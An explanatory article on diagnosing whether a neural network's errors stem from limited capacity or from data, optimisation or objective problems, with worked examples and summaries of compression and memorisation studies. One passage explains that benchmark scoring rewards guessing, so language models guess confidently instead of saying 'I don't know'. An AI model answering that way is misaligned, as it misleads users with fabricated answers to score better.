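# Detecting limited capacity in neural networks before deployment

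## What capacity is and what else causes errors

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights. Its input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, which passes through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by weights, adds up the products, and applies a fixed non-linear function, called the activation function, to the sums. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to lower the loss, which measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones on a set of examples. The architecture is the number of layers, their sizes and how they connect. Engineers choose it before training, and training does not change it.

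A network's capacity is the range of functions its size and design allow it to compute, and the amount of information it can store. A network without enough capacity for a task will make errors on it however well it is trained. But a network can also fail because it had too few examples, because training stopped too early, or because training rewarded something other than what the user wanted. These causes need very different remedies, even though the wrong answers they produce may look the same.

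### One architecture, many functions

*Topological properties of the set of functions generated by neural networks* (Petersen, Raslan and Voigtlaender, 2018) distinguishes a network's weights from the function they compute. For example, a very small network might have two inputs, one hidden layer of three units, and a single output. Each hidden unit has one weight per input plus an added constant, so the layer has nine numbers. The output has three weights and a constant, which adds four more. Each choice of these 13 numbers gives one function of two variables, and the model family is the set of all functions that can be obtained this way.

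The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is a common activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero. With ReLU, every member of the small family is a surface of flat pieces with at most three straight creases. If the correct surface is a smooth bowl, training can at best find the creased surface closest to it.

Large language models are families of this kind with billions of weights. Their inputs and outputs are tokens, which are words or parts of words. One run through all the layers, called a forward pass, produces one new token. The software appends that token to the text, then runs the network on the longer text.

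### Where a network can run short

The simplest limit on capacity is storage. If each of the 13 weights occupies 16 bits, the whole network holds 208 bits and has at most 2²⁰⁸ different settings. There are 2²⁰⁹ ways to label 209 different inputs "yes" or "no", so the network cannot produce at least half of those labellings, however it is trained. This count is crude because it ignores how the layers use the weights. *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth* (Yang and Yang, 2026) gives a finer estimate. It constructs ReLU networks of width W and depth L that memorise any N points, with labels from C classes and a distance of at least δ between points, where W²L² log W is of the order N(log(1/δ) + log C). More points, more classes or closer spacing therefore require a larger network. When log(1/δ) grows in proportion to log N, W²L² of order N is enough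 for suitable widths and depths, so doubling the width lets the network memorise roughly four times as many points.

Depth also limits a network, because each layer must wait for the one before it to finish. The number of layers therefore caps the length of any chain of dependent steps within a forward pass. Adding units to a layer adds parallel computation but hardly lengthens this chain. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) make this point about the transformer, the standard architecture of language models. A transformer computes a great deal in parallel but little in sequence, unless it writes out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, and takes that text back in as input.

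Width matters because each layer passes on a vector of fixed length, which has to hold everything the later layers use. In an extreme case, the last vector is a single number h, and the network scores three candidate tokens by multiplying h by −1, 0.5 and 2. The third token scores highest when h is positive, and the first scores highest when h is negative. The second token never scores higher than both of the others, and changing the multipliers would only change which token has this problem. Real models use vectors with hundreds or thousands of entries, but the same geometry applies.

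Finally, a language model can handle only a limited number of tokens in one request, called its context window. *Computability of Agentic Systems* (2026) proves that a language model with a finite context is equivalent to a finite state machine, a device with a fixed number of internal states. It contrasts this with models of unbounded context, which can in principle run any program. The number of states is extremely large, so in practice it matters more that text outside the window has no effect on the output.

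*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the trigram model, which was dominant in the 1980s and 1990s and predicts each word from the previous two. Suppose half the prompts are "She lost it and was completely out of" and the other half begin with "He" instead, and that the right continuations are "her mind" and "his mind". Both prompts end in "out of", so the model has to give "her" the same probability p after each. It errs with probability 1 − p on the first prompt and p on the second, so its average error rate is one half for every p, and training on more text can't lower it.

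### Why universal approximation does not settle the matter

A well-known theorem seems to contradict all this. In 1989 George Cybenko published a proof that a network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes. More exactly, take a continuous function f on a closed and bounded region K, and any tolerance ε > 0. Then there are a number of units N and weights aᵢ, wᵢ, bᵢ such that the network

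g(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + a_N σ(w_N·x + b_N)

differs from f(x) by less than ε everywhere in K. Here σ is a sigmoid, an S-shaped activation function. Later versions cover any continuous activation that is not a polynomial.

The theorem chooses N after the function and the tolerance, so N can depend on both. As *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out, the theorem doesn't specify how many units a given accuracy takes or how to find the weights. Networks of a fixed size are often not universal. Petersen and colleagues show that with ReLU, sigmoid or tanh activations, there are continuous functions that no member of a fixed-size family can approximate beyond a certain accuracy. The theorem also covers only the region K, so it doesn't guarantee accuracy on inputs outside it, such as texts longer than any in training.

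Guaranteeing a small error can require a very large network. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews a bound for ReLU networks in which the error shrinks as n^(−s/d), up to logarithmic factors, where n is the number of weights, d the number of inputs and s the number of derivatives of the target function. With ten inputs and s = 1, halving the guaranteed error takes 1,024 times as many weights. Tasks with more structure can need far fewer weights. For functions that satisfy a condition on their frequency content, a result by Andrew Barron gives an error of order N^(−1/2), where N is the number of units, so four times as many units are enough to halve the guaranteed error for any number of inputs. Nobody knows in advance where a real task falls between these cases.

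The rule that greater accuracy requires a larger network has two exceptions. First, mathematicians have built special activation functions that let a network of fixed size approximate every continuous function to any desired accuracy. *Arbitrary-Accuracy Neural Approximation with Optimal Neuron Count and Optimal Bit Complexity* (2026) notes that greater accuracy in such constructions requires larger and more precise weights, so the counting argument above still applies to them when each weight has 16 bits. Second, *Algebraic Representability as the Limiting Regime of Grokking* (2026) describes a design in which the family contains the same functions at every width. When the target lay outside the family, the loss stayed flat and accuracy stayed at chance even on the training examples. Only a different architecture could have helped there, since adding units would not have changed the family.

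### Splitting the error into four terms

Let R(f) be the average loss of a predictor f on new inputs from the same source as the training data. Four predictors matter. One is the best possible predictor of any kind, f*. Another is the best member of the model family, f_F. The member with the lowest loss on the n training examples is f_n, and the network that training delivers is f̂. Then

R(f̂) = R(f*) + [R(f_F) − R(f*)] + [R(f_n) − R(f_F)] + [R(f̂) − R(f_n)].

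The intermediate quantities cancel, so the equation holds by construction. The first term, R(f*), is the irreducible error. The three bracketed terms are the approximation error, the estimation error and the optimisation error. Bottou and Bousquet introduced these three in this form, as averages over random draws of the training set, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*.

Suppose the loss is the share of wrong answers, and the four predictors are wrong on 2%, 7%, 10% and 12% of new inputs. The trained network's 12% then breaks down as follows.

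| Term | Size | What reduces it | What leaves it in place |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Irreducible error | 2 points | A more informative input | Any change to the network or its training |
| Approximation error (capacity) | 5 points | A larger or different architecture | More data, longer training |
| Estimation error | 3 points | More training examples, or a more restricted family | A closer fit to the same examples |
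| Optimisation error | 2 points | Longer training or a better training algorithm | More data by itself |

The trigram model's error of one half is entirely approximation error if the whole sentence counts as the input. If only the last two words counted, the input would not determine the answer, and the same error would be irreducible. The sensible convention is to count everything the user supplies as input.

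A stranger's birthday, by contrast, can't be worked out from a pattern, so a model can only learn it from the data. Kalai and colleagues prove that if 20% of such facts appear exactly once in the training text, a model trained to match that text should get at least about 20% wrong. A network with unlimited storage would do no better, because the missing facts are not in the training text.

Reducing one error term can increase another. To reach the pronoun in "She lost it and was completely out of", a trigram-type model would need the previous eight words instead of two. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the number of possible contexts would rise from 10⁸ to 10³², and hardly any of them would occur in the training text, so the model would be limited by data instead of capacity. Bottou and Bousquet treat it as a general pattern that a larger family of models has a smaller approximation error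 and a larger estimation error. Very large networks can depart from this pattern, an effect called double descent, which is relevant to the experiments on several model sizes.

The optimisation term can be negative. Because f_n fits chance patterns in its sample, a network that stops training early can do better than f_n on new inputs. Jiao and colleagues instead define the term on the training examples, as the gap between the loss that training reached and the lowest loss the family allows. This gap cannot be negative, but the terms then add up to an upper bound on the error rather than the error itself.

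A more serious difficulty is that an evaluator has only f̂. The other three predictors are unknown for almost any real task, so the evaluator can't calculate the four numbers directly and has to infer them from how the error responds to changes.

### When training rewards the wrong thing

Every term above measures the same loss that training lowers. If that loss differs from what the user wants, the network will still do the wrong thing even when the approximation, estimation and optimisation errors are all zero. The sum does not include this problem, which is called objective mismatch.

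Test scoring is a clear example. Most benchmarks for language models give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 points more on average than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues observe that abstaining is never the best response under such grading. If a wrong answer scored −1, the same guess would average 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 points, and abstaining would score higher. A larger network trained under the usual scoring might get more questions right, but it would still guess at the rest.

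The sum also assumes that new inputs resemble the training data and that the training data are correct. If users ask about something unlike the training examples (distribution shift), or if the training text contains falsehoods, none of the four terms describes the resulting errors. "Failure to generalise", meaning good results in training and poor ones afterwards, can therefore result from estimation error or distribution shift.

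### What some weights could do and what training finds

So far, capacity has meant the functions that a model can express with some value of its parameters. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2017) calls this representational capacity and distinguishes it from effective capacity, the functions that a given training procedure can reach on some dataset. The procedure includes the learning rate and the number of passes through the data, so longer training can raise effective capacity without changing the architecture. In the paper's experiments on images of handwritten digits, networks took longer to reach a perfect score on the training examples when the network was smaller or the dataset was larger. These delays were longer when noise replaced some of the images.

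The number of weights in a network is a poor guide to how much it will fit. *Just How Flexible are Neural Networks in Practice?* (2024) reports that the data and virtually every component of the training routine affect how much a network fits.

The border between "cannot" and "did not" is also less sharp than the two definitions suggest. No ReLU network can compute a step from 0 to 1 exactly, because ReLU networks compute continuous functions. Two units can approximate it with a ramp of width δ, which gives an average error of δ/2 over an interval of length one. An average error of 0.001 requires a slope of 500, and smaller errors require steeper slopes, with no limit. Petersen and colleagues prove more generally that when a target has no best approximation in the family, the weights grow without bound as the networks' error approaches the lowest possible value. The approximation error for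 the step is zero in theory, but a training run with finite steps and finite precision will stop short of that, and the remaining error will look like a failure of optimisation.

### Two moments before deployment

Some limits can be calculated from the architecture alone, before training starts. The storage of the weights and the length of the context window are simple examples. Sequential depth is harder to calculate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated that the largest of Google's Gemma 3 language models can carry out at most 11,662 elementary steps in sequence between one token and the next, at its maximum input length. A bound of this kind holds for every setting of the weights. It can rule out a task that provably needs more steps, but it does not show that the model will manage a task that needs fewer.

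After training, an evaluator can test the actual weights, but the results reflect the combined effects of effective capacity, data, objective and prompt. Someone has to separate these effects before choosing a remedy. Approximation error may require a new architecture and a new training run, which is the most expensive remedy and won't help if the scoring rule caused the problem.

Letter counting shows how hard it can be to distinguish limited capacity from other causes of error. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", the language model DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason in writing, spelled the word out and reliably counted one D. Assuming the two models had similar training data, Kalai and colleagues infer that V3 was a poor model for the task and that unfamiliar input mattered less. This is plausible, but R1 had additional training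 and also wrote out its steps. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether V3's weights were unable to count the letters in a forward pass or V3 had only not learned to spell the word out first.

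## How a shortage of capacity shows in a model's errors

When a network is too small to fit everything in its training data, its errors are spread unevenly over the inputs. Training lowers the average loss, and each kind of input counts towards that average in proportion to how often it occurs. Always failing on a kind of input that makes up 1% of the data adds a tenth as much to the average loss as always failing on one that makes up 10%. Among the models a small network can represent, the one with the lowest average loss therefore tends to get common cases right and rare ones wrong.

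The amount of capacity a pattern takes up also matters. Suppose a network has room either for one complicated rule that covers 10% of inputs or for five simple rules that cover 3% each. The simple rules together remove 15 points of error, and the complicated one removes 10. The network therefore reaches its lowest average loss by leaving out the complicated rule, even though that rule applies more often than any one of the simple rules.

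### Two switches and a light

A stair light has two switches, one on each floor, and is on when exactly one switch is up. This function is called exclusive or (XOR). Suppose a classifier has to predict whether the light is on from the switches, and the four combinations of switch positions occur with the frequencies below.

| Lower switch | Upper switch | Light | Frequency | Best linear classifier |
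| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| down | down | off | 40% | off |
| up | up | off | 30% | off |
| down | up | on | 25% | on |
| up | down | on | 5% | off (wrong) |

A linear classifier codes "down" as 0 and "up" as 1, computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b, and predicts "on" when the result is above zero. To get every position right, it would need

b ≤ 0,  w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0,  w₂ + b > 0,  w₁ + b > 0.

Adding the first two conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0, and adding the last two gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, so no weights can satisfy all four. Any three of the conditions can be satisfied together. For example, with w₁ = −1, w₂ = 1 and b = −0.5, the classifier is right on every row except the last. The best linear classifier therefore gets the rarest position wrong every time but still has an overall accuracy of 95%.

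More data doesn't help. Going from a thousand observations to a million raises the number of examples of the rare position from about 50 to about 50,000, but the best linear classifier stays the same. A network with two hidden ReLU units can get all four positions right.

Logistic regression, the usual way to fit a linear classifier, adjusts the probability of each answer rather than counting mistakes directly. With the frequencies above, the fitted model correctly favors "on" when only the upper switch is up, giving it a probability of about 80%. When only the lower switch is up, "on" is also correct, but the model gives it a probability of about 0.7%. A filter that catches uncertain predictions would miss this error, because the model assigns more than 99% to the wrong answer.

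The classifier is right when both switches are up and when both are down. It fails only when the lower switch is up and the upper one is down, a combination that is rare in the training data. A tester who saw only the scores would probably call this a failure to generalise, and the obvious advice is to collect more examples of that combination.

Following the advice would lower accuracy in use from 95% to 75%. With six times as many examples of the rare position, the frequencies in the training data become 32%, 24%, 20% and 24%. The least common position is now the one with only the upper switch up, so the best linear classifier gets that one wrong. That position still makes up 25% of cases in actual use. The tester could have avoided this by checking the classifier's results on the rare position in the original training data. The classifier gets it wrong there too, which rules out a failure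 to generalise, since that requires good results in training.

### A lower bound on a language model's errors

Kalai and colleagues prove a related limit for language models. They use the model as a judge of answers, which accepts an answer if the model gives it a probability above some threshold t and rejects it otherwise. Varying the weights and the threshold produces a family of judges, G. The quantity opt(G) is the lowest error rate that any judge in G achieves on a test where half the cases are right answers and half are wrong answers picked at random. If every question has exactly one right answer and at least C possible answers, the rate at which the model itself gives wrong answers satisfies

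err ≥ 2(1 − 1/C) · opt(G).

If the threshold t is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, an answer to which the model gives probability p passes with probability p. The judge then rejects a right answer as often as the model would have answered wrongly. Right answers are half the test, so these mistakes add err/2 to the judge's error. On each question the model divides its probability of error among at least C − 1 wrong answers. A wrong answer picked at random therefore passes with an average probability of at most err/(C − 1), which adds at most err/(2(C − 1)) to the judge's error. The sum is at most (err/2) · C/(C − 1). Some fixed threshold does at least as well as this average, so opt(G) is also at most (err/2) · C/(C − 1), and rearranging gives the bound.

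The trigram model gives "her mind" the same probability after the "She" prompt and the "He" prompt, so the judge must accept that answer after both or reject it after both. Either way, it is right once and wrong once. The same is true of "his mind", so opt(G) = 1/2 whatever the weights, and with C = 2 the model's error rate is at least 1/2. For the stair light, opt(G) and the bound are both 5%. As the number of possible answers grows, the factor multiplying opt(G) approaches 2. If the best judge were wrong on 10% of cases and each question had 100 possible answers, the model's error rate would be at least 19.8%.

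This inequality is more useful for explaining errors than for diagnosing them. Nobody can compute opt(G) for a large network, because it is a minimum over all settings of the weights. Training a judge gives only an upper limit on opt(G), the judge's own error rate, but the bound requires a lower limit. The bound also weakens when a question has several valid answers, because Kalai and colleagues then subtract the ratio of valid to wrong answers and a term for miscalibration, a mismatch between the model's probabilities and the actual frequencies. The miscalibration term is necessary because a model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors.

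### What networks lose when they shrink

Engineers can observe the trade-off more easily by shrinking a network that performs well and comparing its errors before and after. They routinely shrink networks to save memory. Pruning sets a share of the weights to zero, and quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits. The data and the objective stay the same, so any new errors come from the lost capacity or from the way the engineers removed it.

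In an early and influential experiment, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (*What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, 2019) trained 30 copies of an image classifier at each of several pruning levels on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Removing 90% of the weights lowered average accuracy only from 76.68% to 72.60%. But the accuracy of 637 classes shifted significantly relative to the average, and the classes that fell relative to it moved further, on average, than those that rose. A test at the 5% level flags about 50 of 1,000 classes by chance, so the 68 classes that shifted at 30% pruning are weak evidence, but the 637 at 90% are far more than chance would produce.

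The researchers also looked for individual images that the pruned and unpruned networks usually labelled differently. At 90% pruning, these made up 10.27% of the test images. They were already hard for unpruned networks, which got 39.81% of a sample of them right, against 76.75% for the whole test set. Eighty-five people then examined 1,230 affected and unaffected images. Of the affected ones, 43.55% required a fine distinction, such as rock crab against fiddler crab, compared with 8.9% of the others. This fits the idea that a smaller network loses what takes a lot of capacity to fit. However, the participants also judged the official label wrong or inadequate for 20.05% of the affected images and 8.90% of the others, so some of the apparent errors may not be errors.

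Medical images allow a more direct test of rarity, because some diseases are hundreds of times more common than others. In *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability*, Khalid, Saleem and colleagues (2026) applied four pruning methods to two network designs, using chest X-rays and photographs of skin lesions. In the X-ray set, the most frequent class had 44,625 training images and the rarest had 88. Compared with common classes, rarer ones generally lost a fifth of their score at milder pruning and lost more of it when 95% of the weights were removed, though there were exceptions.

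Two of the four methods removed weights from a trained network without retraining it. This may do more damage than the smaller size alone would, because a retrained network with equally few weights might do better. The other two selected the weights first and trained the reduced network afterwards, which comes closer to testing what the smaller network can learn. Rare classes suffered more under both procedures, which makes the result more informative about capacity. Khalid and colleagues hypothesize that networks represent common diseases redundantly, so a network can lose some weights and still recognize those diseases. Small test samples add uncertainty, since one X-ray class had only 55 images.

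Small language models show a similar pattern with rare words. Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak (2026), in *Saying, Not Knowing*, asked 27 models to define 429 rare English words and use them in sentences, then repeated the test on versions compressed from 16 bits per weight to as few as about 2.6. Compression reduced success at defining the words by 20% to 67% in models with fewer than 2 billion weights. Success fell more for rare words than for common ones in all eight of these models, and the difference was significant in six. Most models with more than about 3 billion weights could still define the words. One small model correctly defined "dirge" as a mournful song before compression. Afterwards it denied that the word was standard English, yet still wrote "We decided to take a dirge through Europe". A test that checked only whether the model could use the word in a sentence would have missed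 the loss.

*ACE-Compression* (2026) reports that compressed models keep broad academic knowledge better than specialised knowledge about particular roles, and that the gap is wider under pruning than under quantisation. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) summarises research that also found models getting worse at using long texts and at handling languages with little training data.

*The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite pattern on one of its two question sets. The study applied 11 compression methods to three language models with 8 to 9 billion weights and asked them about well-known and obscure subjects. The models stayed most accurate on well-known facts, but on that set they lost a larger proportion of those facts than of obscure ones. Results on the other set were less consistent. Proportions can mislead when the starting scores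 differ. For example, a fall from 45% to 36% loses a fifth of the correct answers, while a fall from 15% to 13.5% loses a tenth.

Singh and colleagues see no conflict with their own results, because models of 8 to 9 billion weights were also robust in their test, and because the popularity of a subject differs from the frequency of a word. Selection may also matter, since a full-sized model fails on most obscure facts, and the few it gets right may be unusually easy to store or guess. Rarity is a reason to suspect limited capacity, but it does not reliably predict which answers a smaller model will lose.

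### Errors that repeat and errors that vary

The linear classifier gives the same wrong answer whenever someone raises only the lower switch. Language models usually choose each token at random according to its probability, so they can answer the same question differently on each attempt. Asking a question repeatedly can therefore help separate systematic errors from random ones, and a limit on capacity might seem certain to cause systematic errors.

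Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this by collecting at least 30 answers to each question. For a multiple-choice question whose right answer is A, write A as (1, 0, 0, 0), B as (0, 1, 0, 0) and so on. The average of the sampled answers is then also a list of four numbers. The squared distance between this average and the right answer is the squared bias. The variance is the average squared distance between the individual answers and their average. Together they add up to the total error:

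error = bias² + variance.

Error-incoherence is the total variance over a set of questions divided by the total error. It runs from 0, when every error is systematic, to 1, when every error is random.

| Answers over many samples | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B equally often | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All four equally often | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
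| A in 90% of samples, B in 10% | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.9 |

The main multiple-choice results use a version of this calculation based on log probabilities, and the squared-distance version gave similar results. Thirty samples were enough for stable averages over a question set, but not necessarily for single questions. An answer that a model gives 2% of the time has about a 55% chance of not appearing in 30 samples.

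Larger models made fewer errors overall, but how the mix of errors changed with size depended on the difficulty of the questions. The researchers tested Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion weights and used the length of the largest model's reasoning as a proxy for difficulty. As the models grew, error-incoherence fell on easy questions but tended to stay level or rise on the hardest ones, where bias shrank faster than variance. The trend on the hardest questions was noisy, and the Llama 3 models were an exception on one benchmark. In a separate experiment, small transformers with 47,000 to 5 million weights learned to imitate a step-by-step search for the minimum of a function. As these models grew, bias again fell much faster than variance.

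These results fit the view that a larger network removes some systematic errors, but they do not show that every systematic error comes from a lack of capacity. Suppose a large network learned about the stair light from a logbook that wrongly listed it as "off" whenever only the lower switch was up. For that position, the network would answer "off" in all 30 samples, just like the linear classifier, and its error-incoherence would also be 0. Extra capacity would help the linear classifier but not the large network, because the large network's error comes from the logbook, which would need to be corrected.

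A wrong objective can also produce high bias. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into two parts: the average difference between a model's behaviour and its training objective, and the difference between that objective and what the designers intended. A capacity limit can contribute only to the first part. They believed that their tasks involved no meaningful error in the objective, and they assumed that the answer keys contained no mistakes. An evaluator of an unfamiliar model has to check both assumptions before drawing conclusions from a high bias.

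Too little training data can also produce bias in this sense. Statisticians traditionally measure bias and variance by retraining a model several times, so accidental patterns in a small dataset show up as variance. Hägele and colleagues instead kept each trained model fixed and varied only the random choice of tokens and, in some tests, the examples in the prompt. A fixed model that has learned an accidental pattern can repeat the resulting mistake in every output.

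Errors caused by a capacity limit do not always look systematic. A trigram model that gives "her mind" and "his mind" equal probability will choose between them at random, with an error-incoherence of 0.5. If the software instead always chose the most probable continuation, with ties going to "her mind", the answers would stop varying and the error-incoherence would drop to 0. The model's weights and its average error rate of one half would not change.

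Averaging several answers is a more useful check. When Hägele and colleagues averaged groups of up to 32 answers from OpenAI's o4-mini model, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the group size and the bias stayed the same. If averaging repairs an error, the existing weights already make the right answer more likely than the alternatives, and a larger network is not the only remedy. The trigram model correctly fails this check because its answers have the same distribution after both prompts, so combining them cannot show whether "She" or "He" is right.

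### Signs of limited capacity and their innocent explanations

Each observation below is a reason to test for limited capacity. Each also has an ordinary explanation that a tester should rule out first.

| Sign | Innocent explanation |
| --- | --- |
| Average accuracy is high, but errors cluster on rare kinds of input | Training included too few examples of them, or the test has too few to measure them |
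| The model fails on the same kinds of input in its training data | Training stopped too early, or the labels are wrong |
| Extra examples of one failing kind move the errors to another | The new training overwrote earlier learning that the network had room to keep |
| Two inputs that need different answers always get the same one | Software removed the difference before the input reached the network |
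| The same wrong answer appears in nearly every sample | Training rewarded that answer, or the answer key is wrong |
| Compression harms some kinds of input much more than others | The method did damage that retraining would repair, or those inputs have doubtful labels |
| Accuracy falls as inputs get longer | Training included few long inputs |
| The model invents answers about obscure facts | The facts were missing from the training text, or the scoring rewarded guesses |

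## What can be learned from one trained model

An evaluator who suspects a capacity limit often has one trained network, its training data and no budget to train others at full size. Several checks are still possible, and a sensible first one is to estimate how well any predictor could do on the task, because a network that already performs that well has enough capacity for it.

### Estimating the floor

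No predictor can have a lower error than the irreducible error. The simplest way to estimate the irreducible error is to check the test labels for mistakes. If 1% of the labels are wrong in a way that nobody could predict, even a perfect model will appear to fail on 1% of the test.

When a question is ambiguous, answers from several people per input can be used to estimate the error floor, the lowest error rate any model can achieve. Suppose each label records one person's yes-or-no answer, and a share η of all people would say "yes" to a particular input. The best predictor gives the majority's answer, which differs from the label with probability min(η, 1 − η). The floor is the average of this probability over all inputs. If people are unanimous about 95% of images and split 80 to 20 on the rest, the floor is 0.05 × 20% = 1%.

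Nobody knows η exactly, so evaluators ask several people to label each image and use the share who choose each class. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proves that any bias in the resulting estimate of the optimal error is downward. For example, if 80% of people would choose one class for an image and 20% the other, three people will all agree 52% of the time, and the estimated error for that image will be zero. Otherwise the minority share is one third, so the average estimate is 16% instead of 20%. Asking more people reduces the bias. CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, has about 50 human answers for each test image. For a two-class version of it, the bias is at most 0.28 percentage points.

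A stronger model puts an upper limit on the floor, because the floor cannot exceed the true error rate of any real predictor. The CIFAR-10 answers fail this check because they imply a floor higher than the test error of a Vision Transformer (a transformer that classifies images), which is wrong on only 0.05% of the two-class test. Ushio and colleagues attribute this to the labelling conditions. People gave the repeated answers after seeing images shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, whereas the original labels came mainly from the search terms that had found the full-size pictures, so the answers measured the ambiguity of a harder task. With answers collected under the right conditions, a model error well below the floor would suggest that test data had leaked into the training data.

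Calibration (matching the actual frequencies) is not enough to make a model's own probabilities a good substitute for human answers. If the correct answer is "yes" for half of all inputs, a model that always gives 50% is perfectly calibrated, but its probabilities would imply an error floor of 50% even on a task with no ambiguity.

### Comparing the floor with training and validation error

Validation error is the error on examples held back from training. Suppose the floor is 1%, the training error 8% and the validation error 9.5%. The network does only 1.5 points worse on new examples than on its training data, so more data would probably help little. The larger problem is the 7-point gap between the floor and the training error, which shows that the network underfits, meaning it has failed to learn the examples it trained on.

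Apart from sampling noise, the 7-point gap is a lower bound on the sum of the approximation error and the optimisation error on the training examples. The comparison does not show how much each error contributes, and at least four causes could produce the same numbers.

| Cause | Why training error stays high | A cheap check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Size | No setting of the weights fits the data | None that settles the matter |
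| Optimiser | Good weights exist, but training did not reach them | Continue training briefly with a different learning rate |
| Regularisation | Training penalises the weights that would fit | Remove the penalty and continue training |
| Features | Preprocessing removes information the answer depends on | Look for processed inputs that are identical but have different labels |

In *Unveiling Multi-regime Patterns in SciML*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained networks to solve physical equations and found that high training and test errors mostly reflected difficult optimisation. For an equation describing how a flow carries a substance along, standard training worked up to a flow coefficient of about 25, while a method that imposed the equation as a strict constraint worked up to about 50. Someone who had tried only standard training at a coefficient of 40 could easily have concluded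 that the network was too small.

The comparison is more useful when made separately for each kind of input. Overall, the best linear classifier for the stair light seems to underfit only mildly, but on the rare switch position its training and validation errors are both 100%.

A training error below the floor means that the network has memorised answers that no rule could predict, so limited capacity is unlikely to explain its errors on new inputs of the same kind.

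### Text that appears only once

Comparing training and validation loss reveals little about the main training stage of a language model. Developers train the model on most of the text only once, and the loss on each passage is computed before the weights are adjusted to it, so the training loss already measures performance on new text. The two losses will therefore be nearly equal whether a model has too little capacity or too little data, even though the model with too little data has a large estimation error.

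The 7-billion-weight version of the open language model OLMo-2 was trained on 4 trillion tokens of text in its first stage of training (Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues, 2026, *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*). That is roughly 570 tokens per weight.

The lowest achievable loss is also unknown. Each passage has only one actual continuation, and asking 50 people to guess it measures how people guess, not how predictable the text is. Developers can extrapolate this minimum, but only from the losses of models of several sizes. The comparison becomes useful again in fine-tuning, where a model may see a small dataset several times. It also helps on tasks such as multiplication, where every question has one right answer and the minimum loss is zero.

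### Fitting a few examples, then random labels

A quick test for faults in the training setup is to turn off regularisation and train the network on perhaps 20 examples until it gets them all right. Almost any network in practical use has the capacity to fit 20 examples, so failure points to a bug, an unsuitable learning rate, or identical inputs with different labels.

Success is very weak evidence of sufficient capacity. The linear classifier for the stair light can fit any three of the four switch positions. The rare position, which occurs 5% of the time, is absent from 20 random observations with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, and the classifier will then pass even though it cannot represent the rule.

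A harder test uses the whole dataset but replaces the labels with random ones. No rule connects the images to the labels, so the network has to memorise them. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, found that standard image classifiers could do this. Several reached 100% training accuracy on CIFAR-10 with random labels. A larger one fitted 95.20% of more than a million random labels in 1,000 classes, although the researchers had not adjusted the training settings for the task. On new CIFAR-10 images, the memorising networks were wrong about 90% of the time, the same error rate as guessing among ten classes.

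A network that passes can store that many arbitrary labels for those inputs with that training procedure. If the same network has a high training error on the true labels, its size is very unlikely to be the reason. But passing does not show that any member of the family follows the true rule on other inputs. In *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) trained 20 networks from different starting weights on the same random labels. The networks agreed almost perfectly on the training images but gave increasingly confident, conflicting answers on new ones.

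Failure to memorise the data is harder to interpret than success, because a change in training can cause it even when the architecture stays the same. Zhang and colleagues found that AlexNet fitted 99.82% of the random labels on CIFAR-10 without weight decay, a penalty on large weights, but failed to learn them with it. On images of random pixels, one of Attri and Guth's networks memorised the full dataset when the batch size (the number of examples used for each adjustment of the weights) and the learning rate stayed fixed. When both grew with the dataset, the network had not finished after 100 passes through the data.

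The gap between representational and effective capacity can be large. Zhang and colleagues prove that a ReLU network with 2n + d weights can produce any labelling of n inputs of d numbers each, so just over 100,000 weights would be enough for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. Yet a network with one hidden layer and about 12 times as many weights got 0.66% of the labels wrong after being trained on those images with random labels.

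*Just How Flexible are Neural Networks in Practice?* extends the pass-or-fail test to measure how many examples a network can fit. The procedure trains a network on a small random sample, then trains it again from scratch on larger ones until it can no longer fit every example. After a failure, the run is repeated with three more random seeds. The procedure also checks that training has settled at a minimum of the loss, so that a run stopped too early does not count as a limit. The networks usually fitted far fewer examples than they had weights. Convolutional networks, which are suited to images, were an exception. They could fit more images than they had weights when the labels were correct, but not when the labels were random. A network that fails to fit random labels may therefore still be large enough for a task with a pattern to learn.

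Attri and Guth measured how the width a network needs grows with the size of the dataset. For random labels, the required width rose roughly as the 0.4th power of the number of images, so doubling the dataset required about a third more width. Measurements of the bits stored per weight extend the same idea to language models.

### Diagnosis from the loss landscape

None of these checks shows whether high training error comes from the network's size or from the optimiser. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *MD tree*, tried to distinguish the two using the loss landscape, the surface in which each setting of the weights is a location and the loss is its height. They considered four sources of failure: too few weights, too little data, an optimiser setting that is too low, and one that is too high. In most of their work, the optimiser setting was the batch size.

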